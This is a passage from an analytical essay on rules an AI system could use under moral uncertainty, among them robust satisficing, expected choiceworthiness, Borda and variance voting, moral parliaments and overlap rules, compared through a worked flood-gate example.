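Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, at the German Aerospace Center, tried to replace the worldviews with more detailed value profiles. In *Implementing societal values as drivers for performance indicators to improve resilience analysis* (2022), they found that even slight changes in values could make the lake model behave very differently. The following year they built 49 "value personas" from four values: wealth, novelty, respect for rules and care for nature. Each value can be low, medium or high. Wealth is opposed to care for nature, and novelty to respect for rules. Two opposed values cannot both be high or both be low, so each pair has seven possible combinations, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

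Schönwandt and colleagues worked out what each persona wants by scoring the link between each value and each outcome from 0 to 5. Care for nature, for example, scores 5 for the lake's health and 1 for economic output, while wealth scores 2 for the lake's health and 5 for economic output. The personas are therefore different weightings of the same list of outcomes, and their disagreements are milder than those between ethical theories.

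The best policies for different personas varied widely, sometimes even between personas that differed only slightly. Every persona that wanted purely fixed regulation ended up with a poor economy, and none that wanted purely adaptive regulation did. The researchers trace this result to how they built the model. Care for nature pushes a persona towards fixed regulation and also lowers the level of pollution that the model treats as critical, from 0.9 for a persona that loves novelty and disregards nature to 0.2 for one devoted to rules and nature. A lake's actual fragility does not depend on how much someone cares about it, though people who care about nature may well tend to believe that it is fragile. An AI system that built its ethical theories this way would confuse its moral uncertainty with errors about the world.

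Schönwandt and colleagues did not get as far as looking for one policy that would be robust for all 49 personas. They also stopped their search after 10,000 iterations, although trial runs suggested that it needed at least 20,000, and about 80,000 for some personas. When they reran Lempert and Turner's three worldviews with the same parameters, they got noticeably different results, including a single egalitarian policy where the original study had found a range. They mention a different software package and an unknown random seed as possible reasons.

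This work provides little evidence that a policy acceptable to everyone usually exists. It does suggest that such a policy becomes harder to find as the list of values grows, which is a reason to count how many values a policy satisfies instead of requiring it to satisfy all of them. If no lake policy is good enough for all 49 personas, a planner can still choose one that is good enough for 41.

### Satisficing within one ethical theory

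In *Robust-satisficing ethics in intelligence*, Ben-Haim (2021) applies robust satisficing directly to ethics, in the setting of espionage. Ben-Haim observes that the established approaches each try to optimise something. Kantians seek the greatest fidelity to moral principles, pragmatic realists the fullest achievement of righteous goals (usually the national interest), and consequentialists the best balance of good over bad. Ben-Haim proposes that, under deep uncertainty, an agency should instead decide how much fidelity, achievement or net good is enough, and choose the operation that would deliver that much across the widest range of unknown futures.

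Suppose an agency can learn about a planned attack either by recruiting an informant inside the group or by watching the group from outside. On the agency's best estimate, the informant would save more lives. But if the group is a little more suspicious than the agency believes, it will find and kill the informant, and the operation will do more harm than good. Watching from outside saves fewer lives but works even if the estimate is badly wrong. A consequentialist who chooses the option with the best estimated outcome recruits the informant, while one who follows Ben-Haim watches from outside, provided that this saves enough lives to meet the requirement.

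The uncertainty in this method concerns facts. The agency decides beforehand which ethical quantity it cares about, and Ben-Haim's own demonstration uses consequentialism throughout. A Kantian and a consequentialist could both apply the method, arrive at different operations, and find nothing in it to settle their disagreement. An earlier paper, *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (2018), includes an example of robust satisficing when analysts are uncertain about alternative theories, but its subject is knowledge in strategic intelligence, not ethics. Still, the proposal supplies an idea that a rule for moral uncertainty needs, which is that each ethical theory can come with its own level of "good enough". (Whether a Kantian should accept that there is such a thing as enough fidelity to principle is a question about where thresholds come from.)

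### The rule for ethical theories

For deep moral uncertainty, the rule has to hold the facts fixed and vary the theory. Let T be the set of theories considered. For each theory t in T, let CWₜ(o) be the choiceworthiness of option o, and let rₜ be the threshold, both on that theory's own scale. Then

Coverage(o) = (number of theories t in T for which CWₜ(o) ≥ rₜ) ÷ (number of theories in T).

Robust satisficing selects the option with the greatest coverage. If several options tie, it discards any that is worse than some other option under every theory. Comparing the tied options only with each other gives the same result as comparing them with all the options, because an option that is better than a tied one under every theory reaches every threshold the tied one reaches, and so must also be tied.

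The tie-break avoids a familiar objection to satisficing. The philosopher Michael Slote held that it can be rational to sell a house for a good price when one could get a higher price with no extra trouble, because the lower price is already good enough. Many people find this hard to accept. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a robust satisficer need not accept it, since being good enough in the most cases can be necessary for choosing an option without being sufficient. But several options may survive the tie-break, each better than the others under some theory. Designers then have to add some other way to choose between them, such as a lottery or a request for a human decision.

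Coverage does not depend on the units of the scores, because a theory's threshold changes along with its scale. We can even count coverage without scores, as long as each theory divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Even an incomplete theory can sometimes do this. For example, a theory that cannot rank the wetland against the fishing village may still imply that destroying both is unacceptable.

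If the facts are uncertain too, the system can pair each theory with each possible future and choose the option that is good enough in the largest share of pairs. This is close to the planners' original definition, but it uses thresholds where theirs uses small regret.

An AI system and its designers could apply the rule in these steps:

1. The designers list the theories before they deploy the system. RAND's planners say that an ideal set of futures would include every plausible one in which some candidate plan fails by somebody's values. By analogy, the list should include any plausible theory that would condemn an option the system might take.
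2. They set a threshold for each theory, also beforehand, so that it does not depend on which options turn up.
3. When a decision arises, the system lists its options and predicts the results of each.
4. It scores the options under each theory, or sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable where a theory provides no scores.
5. It calculates each option's coverage, takes the highest, and applies the tie-break if necessary.
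6. If there is time and no option is good enough under every theory, it tries to modify the leading options to bring in the theories they fail.
7. It reports its choice, the theories under which that choice is not good enough, and the size of each shortfall on that theory's own scale.

The last step matters more for an AI system than for a ministry, because the people affected may have no other way to find out whose values were overridden.

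### The flood gates under robust satisficing

In the flood-gate case, all three thresholds are 50. The system gets these results:

| Option | Welfare | Rights | Priority to the worst off | Theories satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flood the valley without consent | yes (100) | no (10) | no (20) | 1 of 3 |
| B: spread the water over several districts | yes (70) | yes (60) | yes (75) | 3 of 3 |
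| C: flood only consenting owners' land | yes (55) | yes (90) | no (40) | 2 of 3 |
| D: leave the gates alone | no (0) | yes (80) | no (0) | 1 of 3 |

Robust satisficing selects B without using credences or an exchange rate between the theories. B is good enough under every theory, so a rule that requires unanimous acceptance would also permit it.

The system has no failures to report, but a useful report would add that B ranks third of the four options under rights, behind C and D. Any well-founded objection to the decision is likely to be based on rights. If the system had chosen C, it would have reported a shortfall of 10 under priority to the worst off. Leaving the gates alone (D) is worse than C under all three theories, so it is not a neutral fallback when the theories disagree.

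The rule also handles the case of Susan, the doctor who can give a vial of medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. Suppose her thresholds are 90 units if the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and 45 if it counts for nothing. Splitting the vial yields 98 and 49, which meets both thresholds, while giving it all to either patient meets only one. The rule therefore favors splitting, which seemed right from the start, and Susan doesn't have to find the two views equally likely. But her thresholds must tolerate a small shortfall, because splitting would meet neither if they were 99 and 50.

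Both cases contain a good compromise, which is the kind of option the rule is best at finding. In the variant of the flood-gate case, B scores 45 on welfare, just below the threshold, so B and C satisfy two theories each. C is better under welfare and rights, but B is better under priority. Since neither is worse than the other under every theory, the rule leaves the system with both options.

### What speaks for the rule

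The main attraction of robust satisficing is that it needs less information than maximising expected choiceworthiness, which requires a credence in each theory, theories that measure how much better one option is than another, and a way to put their units on one scale. A rule that requires every theory to accept an option uses the same verdicts as robust satisficing, but robust satisficing can still make a choice when no option is acceptable to every theory.

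Several of the planners' other rules fail when applied to ethical theories instead of futures. In the flood-gate table, maximin selects B because it has the best worst score, 60 under rights, compared with C's 40 under priority. Dividing every score in the rights column by ten changes nothing about the theory, but B's worst score becomes 6 and C's becomes 9, so maximin selects C. The choice changes because maximin compares scores from different columns, as minimax regret also does. Under robust satisficing, the rights threshold is also divided by ten, to 5, so B still satisfies all three theories.

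The rule also limits the power of any one theory. Mogensen and Thorstad make the equivalent point about probabilities by imagining a committee in which each member holds one of the estimates that the evidence allows. They object equally to rules that let a single member license a policy however many others advise against it, and to rules that let a single member block it. If the members are ethical theories, a rule that allows whatever is best under at least one theory would let the system flood the valley, because that is the best option for welfare. A rule that allows only what is best under all of them would allow nothing, because each theory ranks a different option first. Robust satisficing gives every theory an equal vote and lets none of them block an option alone. Some will see equal votes as equivalent to equal credences, and the result depends on how the designers count theories.

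Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to argue for counting the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Under plurality voting, each voter names a favourite and the option named most often wins. Starr's domain criterion works like this, with probability assignments as the voters. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which each voter names every acceptable option.

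Suppose that 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting, the mixture wins. Now suppose the ballot has two mixtures, one with a larger subsidy. If the 60 per cent split evenly between them, each mixture gets 30 per cent and the tax wins with 40, although most voters still prefer either mixture to the tax. Under approval voting, most people who accept one mixture would presumably accept the other and could vote for both, so the tax would not benefit from the split.

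This argument seems to carry over to ethical theories without much loss. It may be even stronger for an AI system, whose options are often not as distinct as candidates in an election. For example, "spread the water over several districts" covers thousands of slightly different flood-gate settings. If the system counted favourites, it could change the winner by describing one option more finely than another. With fixed thresholds, splitting B into a hundred versions doesn't change the coverage of A, C and D, and any version that is good enough under all three theories still beats them.

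For this protection, the thresholds must not depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad state this requirement using a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, under which a winning option must still win when some of the other options are removed. Thresholds based on regret, which the planners prefer, can violate this condition. Suppose the system treats an option as good enough when its regret is at most 35. B passes under all three theories and wins. Then two options are added. One scores 106 on welfare, the other scores 96 on rights, and each scores zero on the other two theories. B's regret rises from 30 to 36 under both welfare and rights, so it now satisfies only the priority theory. C satisfies two theories and beats B, although their own scores have not changed. If the thresholds are instead fixed at 50, B wins with or without the added options.

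RAND's planners like to use regret as a measure because it helps decision makers avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection against irrelevant options matters much more. They are probably right for a system that generates its own options, often in ways its designers did not foresee.

Their argument shows only that approval voting is better than plurality voting in this respect. They acknowledge that some other method that needs no thresholds may be better still. For example, one could compare options two at a time and choose the one that a majority of theories prefers to each rival. In the original flood-gate case, this method also selects B, which two of the three theories prefer to each of A, C and D. In the variant, where robust satisficing cannot decide between B and C, pairwise comparison selects C.

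With three theories and three options, majority comparison can produce a cycle in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. It also requires every theory to rank each pair of options, which an incomplete theory sometimes can't do. Robust satisficing is therefore the better policy when the theories can identify unacceptable options but cannot rank the rest. The case for using thresholds is much weaker when every theory ranks every option and one option beats all the others.

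## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Robust satisficing gives a theory that is probably false as much influence as one that is probably true, and it treats falling just short of a theory's threshold the same as failing it catastrophically. An agent with even rough credences, and some idea of how much is at stake under each theory, may want to use that information, and MacAskill and colleagues think it should. Their default rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats ethical theories the way standard decision analysis treats possible futures.

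### Why not follow the likeliest theory

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this "My Favorite Theory", and they object that its answer depends on how finely one divides the theories. In their example, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, so under this rule she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids the killing now has the highest credence, so under the same rule she should not kill, although she is as confident as before that the killing is right.

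Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the rule, count two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different actions. This settles how to count theories, but it divides them very finely. Suppose Tracy is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more than benefits to the better off, but doesn't know exactly how much more. She spreads a credence of 0.98 evenly over 98 versions of this view and has 0.02 left for utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so under the rule she should follow it even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 versions.

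Tracy could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theories make it so, but that rule ignores the stakes. Suppose an agent has 51% credence in the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Going ahead would be a grave wrong if the view is mistaken, while holding back would be only a minor wrong if it is correct. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to go ahead when the agent favours the view so slightly.

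Both rules do badly in the flood gates case. With a credence of 0.4 in welfare and 0.3 in each of the other two theories, both select flooding the valley (option A). But A scores only 10 and 20 on those other theories, which have a combined credence of 0.6.

### Moral doubt and factual doubt

The positive argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is an analogy with other kinds of uncertainty. People are uncertain about history, biology and mathematics, and nobody supposes that each subject needs its own decision rule. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat ethics differently.

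It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

In a second example, a woman is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it would be wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but she is unsure whether chickens do. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding. MacAskill and colleagues find this implication bizarre, and they seem right.

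Rosenqvist (2024), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the analogy with some neighbours who wanted to kill a family of friendly rats. Suppose they were 99.9 per cent certain that rats have no moral standing. These people would never have put out poison that had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a child. Killing a creature that has a 0.1 per cent chance of having moral standing seems comparable. (The comparison assumes that a rat with moral standing would matter as much as a child, which shows how quickly these arguments come to depend on an exchange rate.)

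In a note, MacAskill and colleagues say that an agent with imprecise credences in moral theories would have to depart from maximising expected choiceworthiness, and should do so in the same way as an agent with imprecise credences about facts. So if the planners are right that robust satisficing suits deep uncertainty about the future, the analogy between moral and empirical uncertainty supports using it under deep moral uncertainty too.

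### The formula at the flood gates

For an option o and a set of theories T, let cₜ be the credence in theory t. Then

Expected choiceworthiness(o) = sum over t in T of cₜ · CWₜ(o).

For the moment, suppose that a point in any column of the flood-gate table is worth the same as a point in any other. Let p be the credence in welfare, and divide the rest evenly between rights and priority to the worst off, so that each has (1 − p)/2. The four options then come to:

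- A: 100p + (10 + 20)(1 − p)/2 = 15 + 85p
- B: 70p + (60 + 75)(1 − p)/2 = 67.5 + 2.5p
- C: 55p + (90 + 40)(1 − p)/2 = 65 − 10p
- D: 0p + (80 + 0)(1 − p)/2 = 40 − 40p

B ranks above C and D for every value of p. A ranks above B only when 82.5p > 52.5, that is, when p is above about 0.64. The system therefore floods the valley if p is above that threshold, and otherwise spreads the water over several districts, as it would under robust satisficing.

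In the variant, where B scores only 45 on welfare, its total becomes 67.5 − 22.5p. B is then best when p is below 0.2, C when p is between 0.2 and about 0.53, and A when p is higher. With equal credences, C beats B by 61.7 to 60, so this rule picks C in a case that robust satisficing leaves tied. Small changes in scores also have proportionately small effects under this rule. If B's welfare score fell from 51 to 49, its expected choiceworthiness with equal credences would drop by two thirds of a point, but its coverage would drop from three theories to two.

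All these figures depend on the assumption about units. Suppose instead that the credences are equal and one welfare point is worth k points of either other kind. Leaving out the common factor of one third, A totals 100k + 30 and B totals 70k + 135, so A wins when k is greater than 3.5. Nothing in the table shows whether k is 1 or 4. (Nor does anything stop it from being a billion. A theory with a tiny credence can control the choice by claiming enormous stakes, which philosophers call fanaticism.)

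### Looking for an exchange rate

MacAskill and colleagues hold that exchange rates between theories can be meaningful. On their account, "utilitarianism" names a family of theories that rank options in the same way but differ in how much everything matters. Comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights then means deciding which members of each family deserve most credence. They would decide this as they decide other moral questions, by consulting intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments. This account may explain what an exchange rate is, but it gives the designers of the flood-gate system little help in finding one. The designers would have to divide their credence between versions of the welfare theory with k above and below 3.5, and it is hard to see what evidence they could use.

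Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism (the view Tracy favours) both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but this does not give them a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug that gives a person nine more years. For someone who has lived 16 years, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16, or 1. For someone who has lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is about half a unit. The exchange rate between the theories therefore nearly doubles if it is set using the older person's life instead of the younger's. The same difficulty arises in comparing the welfare and priority columns in the flood-gate table.

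A rate that looks natural can also have absurd results. Brian Hedden considers an agent who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who treats a unit of one as equal to a unit of the other. The agent could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. Expected choiceworthiness favours doing so unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that average happiness should be maximised.

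Earlier writers concluded that nothing useful could be said about how to weigh moral theories against each other without an exchange rate between their units of value. James Hudson called hedging between such theories "clearly impossible". MacAskill and colleagues disagree and draw on voting theory, which has long dealt with voters whose preferences cannot be measured in a common unit.

### The Borda rule

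Some theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's theory, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, without any measure of how much worse. For these theories they recommend the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. The agent multiplies each of an option's scores by its credence in the corresponding theory and adds up the results.

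| Option | Welfare | Rights | Priority to the worst off | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flood the valley without consent | 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| B: spread the water over several districts | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C: flood only consenting owners' land | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D: leave the gates alone | −3 | 1 | −3 | −5 |

With equal credences in the three theories, B and C tie. If the credence in welfare is p and the other two theories split the rest equally, A scores 3p − 4(1 − p)/2, or 5p − 2, B scores 1, and C scores 2 − 3p. So C scores highest when p is below 1/3, B when p is between 1/3 and 0.6, and A when p is above 0.6.

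Pairwise majority comparison also works from rankings alone. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because it fails a test they call Updating Consistency, which requires that raising the credence in a theory not make the result worse by that theory's standards. In their example, a military commander has credence in five theories. When she raises her credence in one of them from 1/16 to 1/4, a standard method of majority comparison switches to an option that this theory ranks lower than the original choice. The Borda rule and robust satisficing with fixed thresholds both pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer Borda scores to a count of thresholds.

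Under the Borda rule, an option that no sensible system would choose can affect how the other options rank, a fault that fixed thresholds avoid. D is such an option, because it is worse than C under every theory. Yet B and C tie only because D comes between them in the rights ranking, which widens C's lead there. If D were unavailable, B would total 2 and C would total 0.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule behaves this way, but reply that the usual reasons for objecting are weak here. Voters can exploit the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences, whereas theories have no preferences to misreport. That is a fair answer to a worry about cheating, but it does not explain why an AI system's choice between B and C should depend on whether its options include one it would never take.

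The result also depends on how the system describes its options. If it lists B as two slightly different gate settings, each version of B totals 3 and C falls to 2. MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves the result unchanged. But in *Vive la Différence?*, a paper on theories that differ in structure, the philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts that anyone can assign these sizes in a principled way without absurd practical results.

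### Variance voting

The Borda rule ignores the sizes of gaps between options, so it discards information when theories provide those sizes. Under the welfare theory, B is 15 points ahead of C and C is 55 points ahead of D, but the Borda rule treats both gaps as two points. For theories that measure gaps but share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues want to give each theory "equal say" in proportion to its credence.

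Ted Lockhart had proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. This gives too much power to theories that sort almost everything into two classes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion people in agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If Lockhart's proposal is applied to all possible choices, a lie counts as being as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony, so the person may not lie to a murderer at the door to save their family.

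Variance voting equalises the spread of the scores instead of the range. The agent subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a geometrical argument in which a theory's scores for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point where all the scores are equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving theories the same standard deviation gives them the same influence.

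The welfare scores average 56.25, with a standard deviation of about 36.3, so A's adjusted score is (100 − 56.25)/36.3, or 1.21. For rights, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 30.8. For priority, they are 33.75 and 27.7.

| Option | Welfare | Rights | Priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.21 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.49 |
| C | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| D | −1.55 | 0.65 | −1.22 |

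To three decimal places, A now totals 1.206p − 1.059(1 − p), and B totals 0.379p + 0.745(1 − p). A has the higher total when 0.827p is greater than 1.804(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.69, and B has the higher total when p is below that. Multiplying the welfare column by ten would not change these totals, because its standard deviation would also be ten times larger.

All three methods select B, spreading the water, when the credence in welfare is between a third and 0.6, so an agent with only a rough credence in that range could use any of them. At 0.62, the Borda rule selects flooding the valley, while the other two still select spreading the water. At 0.66, only variance voting selects spreading it.

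The result of variance voting also depends on options that nobody would take. Without D (leaving the gates alone), the standard deviation of the welfare scores falls from 36.3 to 18.7. In effect, a welfare point then counts for 1.76 rights points instead of 0.85, so A wins when p is above 0.55 instead of 0.69. A system with a credence of 0.6 in welfare would therefore spread the water if D were available and flood the valley if it were not.

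Tarsney gives a more extreme example in which ten theories all rank the same option last out of ten. If that option is very bad according to half of the theories and billions of times worse according to the other half, the second half lose almost all their influence over the choice among the nine reasonable options.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that these methods are procedures for reaching a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare, so there is no true rate for them to get wrong. They tentatively prefer to calculate the spread over only the options at hand. Using all conceivable options would stop the rates from shifting, but nobody knows how to do that. As a compromise, designers might choose a standard set of flood-control decisions and fix the adjustment from that set. The rate would then stay the same from one storm to the next, but it would depend on which examples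 the designers chose.

### How one incomplete theory can spoil a ranking

If a moral theory is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some options uncompared, the agent's overall ranking can be incomplete too. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a theory on which nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. The agent can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. To include the incomplete theory, MacAskill and colleagues consider every way of assigning numbers to the options that respects the rankings the theory does contain. They count one option as better only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every assignment. But some assignments give sparing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives one point, which is enough to outweigh utilitarianism even at a credence of 0.0001. So neither option counts as better.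 Since most important choices benefit some people and not others, the agent would get hardly any advice.

One reply is that the problem arises only if the made-up numbers use the same unit as the utilitarian scores, which there is no reason to assume. If the agent first gives each set of numbers the same spread as the utilitarian scores, no set can overturn the case for saving the hundred lives.

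The reply also works at the flood gates if the credence in an incomplete theory is small enough. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.01 in a fourth theory that leaves all four options unranked, and divides the rest evenly between the other three. After the adjustment, C can be at most 2.83 ahead of B under the fourth theory, however its gaps are filled. Weighted by the credence of 0.01, that lead is only 0.03. B leads C by 0.23 across the other three theories, so B stays first. But if the credence in the fourth theory is above about 0.08, some ways of filling its gaps put C ahead, and the system can no longer rank B and C.

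The reply also has an odd consequence, which Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues. Suppose a theory says that pleasure and beauty both have value but cannot be compared. This theory seems to give pleasure the same value as hedonistic utilitarianism does, yet the reply treats the two theories as having no unit in common. MacAskill and colleagues are not sure that this is a mistake, but for anyone who thinks it is, they sketch a way to adjust the two kinds of value separately.

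### Theories with different structures

An agent may have credence in theories that assign numerical values to options, theories that only rank them, and theories that only sort them into permissible and impermissible. Tarsney adds theories with infinite values and theories with several dimensions of value. Ordinary morality may have no single structure. Its comparisons are precise for the number of people who will receive the same aid but vague for works of art. Its ban on punishing the innocent is also different from assigning that act a very large negative value.

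When some moral theories only rank options and others score them, MacAskill and colleagues turn the rankings into Borda scores, give these the same spread as the other theories' scores, and maximise the expected total. Tarsney objects that this adds information the theories do not contain, and that it is hard to see how to extend the method to theories with stranger structures.

The opposite approach is to use only what all theories have in common, which may be no more than a division between permissible and impermissible options. Robust satisficing is similar, since it uses only whether each theory accepts an option. Tarsney objects that this discards information that clearly matters. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.49 in each of two theories that share a unit. One favours the first option by 100 points, and the other favours the second option by 1 point. A third theory, with a credence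 of 0.02, also favours the second option. A rule that selects the option most likely to be best would select the second, by 0.51 to 0.49, although the first has far more in its favour. Thresholds can retain some of this information, but not all of it, because a theory that favours the second option by a single point may well accept the first.

Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage approach, in which the agent first combines the theories that suit the same method, then combines the results using only what all theories share. In the main example, Betty can stop a runaway truck from killing five people only by blowing it up, along with its innocent driver and a load of irreplaceable art. She has a credence of 0.3 in each of two theories that supply numbers. On the first, which values only pleasure, destroying the truck scores −30 and doing nothing scores −100. On the second, which also values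 art, destroying the truck scores −230 and doing nothing scores −100. The other two theories supply no numbers. One, with a credence of 0.25, permits only destroying the truck, and the other, with a credence of 0.15, permits only doing nothing.

In the first stage, Betty combines the theories that assign numerical values to the options. Destroying the truck scores 0.3 × −30 + 0.3 × −230, or −78, and doing nothing scores −60. In the second stage, these two theories count as a single theory with a credence of 0.6 that favours doing nothing, so doing nothing wins by 0.75 to 0.25. If Betty had just added up the credences of the theories that permit each option, she would have destroyed the truck, by 0.55 to 0.45.

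The second stage ignores the size of a lead in the first stage, as the flood-gate case shows. Suppose the welfare and priority theories share a unit, and the rights theory assigns no numbers but forbids A and permits the other options. With a credence of 0.5 in welfare and 0.25 in each of the others, A beats B in the first stage by only 55 to 53.75. The second stage still counts the welfare and priority theories' full combined credence of 0.75 in favour of A, and the system floods the valley. On these assumptions, A wins when the credence in welfare is above 0.48, compared with 0.64 under expected choiceworthiness.

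MacAskill and colleagues reject procedures with several stages because they violate Updating Consistency. Tarsney replies that their own procedure violates it too. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in three theories. The first two share a unit and put option 1 one point ahead of option 2, while the third puts option 2 one point ahead of option 1. The first theory also gives a third option a score of minus a billion. Because the first two theories share a unit, the agent has to rescale them together, and the huge negative score shrinks their one-point gap to almost nothing. The third theory therefore outweighs them, and option 2 wins. If the agent drops the first theory, option 1 wins, even though that theory favoured option 1. This example seems to remove the main reason for preferring the one-stage procedure, though it does not show that two stages are better.

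Rosenqvist asks why the rule should have to accommodate theories without numbers. If someone said only that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context, nobody would complicate a decision rule to use that remark; they would ask for a clearer one. Perhaps believers in theories without numbers should likewise revise them until they fit expected choiceworthiness. That might be reasonable for a philosopher who is still working out a view, but the designers of a system that acts for other people would be revising those people's views for them.

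### Parliaments, bargains and shares

Credences can also determine each theory's bargaining power instead of its weight in a sum. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the parliament can't choose something that almost everyone opposed.

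Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has the most credence, 0.4, in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and it favours the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her moral parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

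The moral parliament needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory cannot gain influence by implying that the stakes are enormous. Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises than maximising expected choiceworthiness is. An option that is fairly good under two theories often has lower expected choiceworthiness than one that is excellent under one and terrible under the other. They concede that the parliament can choose inconsistently over a series of votes, and that specifying its procedures in full may be as hard as designing an ideal government.

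The flood-gate case casts some doubt on the claim about compromise. With equal credences, if delegates each vote for their own favourite, the vote is a three-way tie and A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance. For the welfare delegates, this lottery is worth (100 + 70 + 55)/3, or 75 on average, while B is worth 70. If they judge lotteries by their average, they have no reason to agree to B. They would agree only if they disliked gambling or received something in return on another vote.

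Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt used the mathematics of bargaining to develop a more exact version, although they tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness. According to a paper on moral uncertainty from the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, the agent in their proposal starts from a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining between the theories failed, and measures how much each theory gains over that point. If the agent has equal credence in each theory, it chooses the option with the largest product of gains. This method also needs no exchange rate, because changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's product by the same factor.

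Imaginary bargainers have no real disagreement point, so the agent must pick one, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose that failure to agree would give each theory its worst available score, which is 0 for welfare, 10 for rights and 0 for priority. B's product is then 70 × 50 × 75, or 262,500, and C's is 55 × 80 × 40, or 176,000, so B wins. If failure to agree means leaving the gates alone (option D), B is worse than D under the rights theory, where B scores 60 and D scores 80. C wins because it is the only option that improves on D under all three theories. If failure to agree means a lottery between the theories' favourites, no available agreement improves on the lottery under all three.

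The same paper proposes dividing the agent's resources among the theories and using each share as its theory recommends. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours spending on global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If each theory counts a dollar spent on its preferred cause as five times as good as a dollar spent on the other, maximising expected choiceworthiness sends all the money to global health. The proposal divides it 60 to 40, which many people will find fairer. It is easiest to apply to money, because one theory's share can be spent without undoing what the others' shares have achieved. Floodwater is harder to divide this way, because using the welfare theory's share of the river to flood even part of the valley without consent would be wrong according to the rights theory.

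## Acting only where ethical theories agree

Weighted sums, votes and bargains all let some theories override others, and people who hold an overridden theory may see no reason to accept the result. Overlap rules avoid this by letting an AI system act only where the theories agree. These rules don't require credences in the theories or an exchange rate between their values. They differ in what the theories must agree on.

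### Three versions of the overlap rule

The strictest version, unanimous ranking, allows the system to take an option only if every theory ranks it best. Unanimous acceptance requires only that every theory find the option good enough. Unanimous improvement permits a change only if every theory counts the result as better than the default, which is whatever happens if the system does not intervene.

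Each version gives a different answer in the flood-gate case:

| Version | Score needed under welfare, rights and priority | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous ranking | 100, 90 and 75 (the best available) | none |
| Unanimous acceptance | at least 50, 50 and 50 (the thresholds) | B |
| Unanimous improvement on D | more than 0, 80 and 0 (the scores of D) | C |

A different option scores highest under each theory, and only spreading the water (B) reaches all three thresholds. But B is not a unanimous improvement on leaving the gates alone (D), because it scores 60 under the rights theory and D scores 80. Flooding the consenting owners' land (C) scores higher than D under every theory, although its score of 40 under priority is below the threshold. Unanimous improvement can therefore permit an option that is unacceptable under one theory, as long as the default is even worse under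 that theory.

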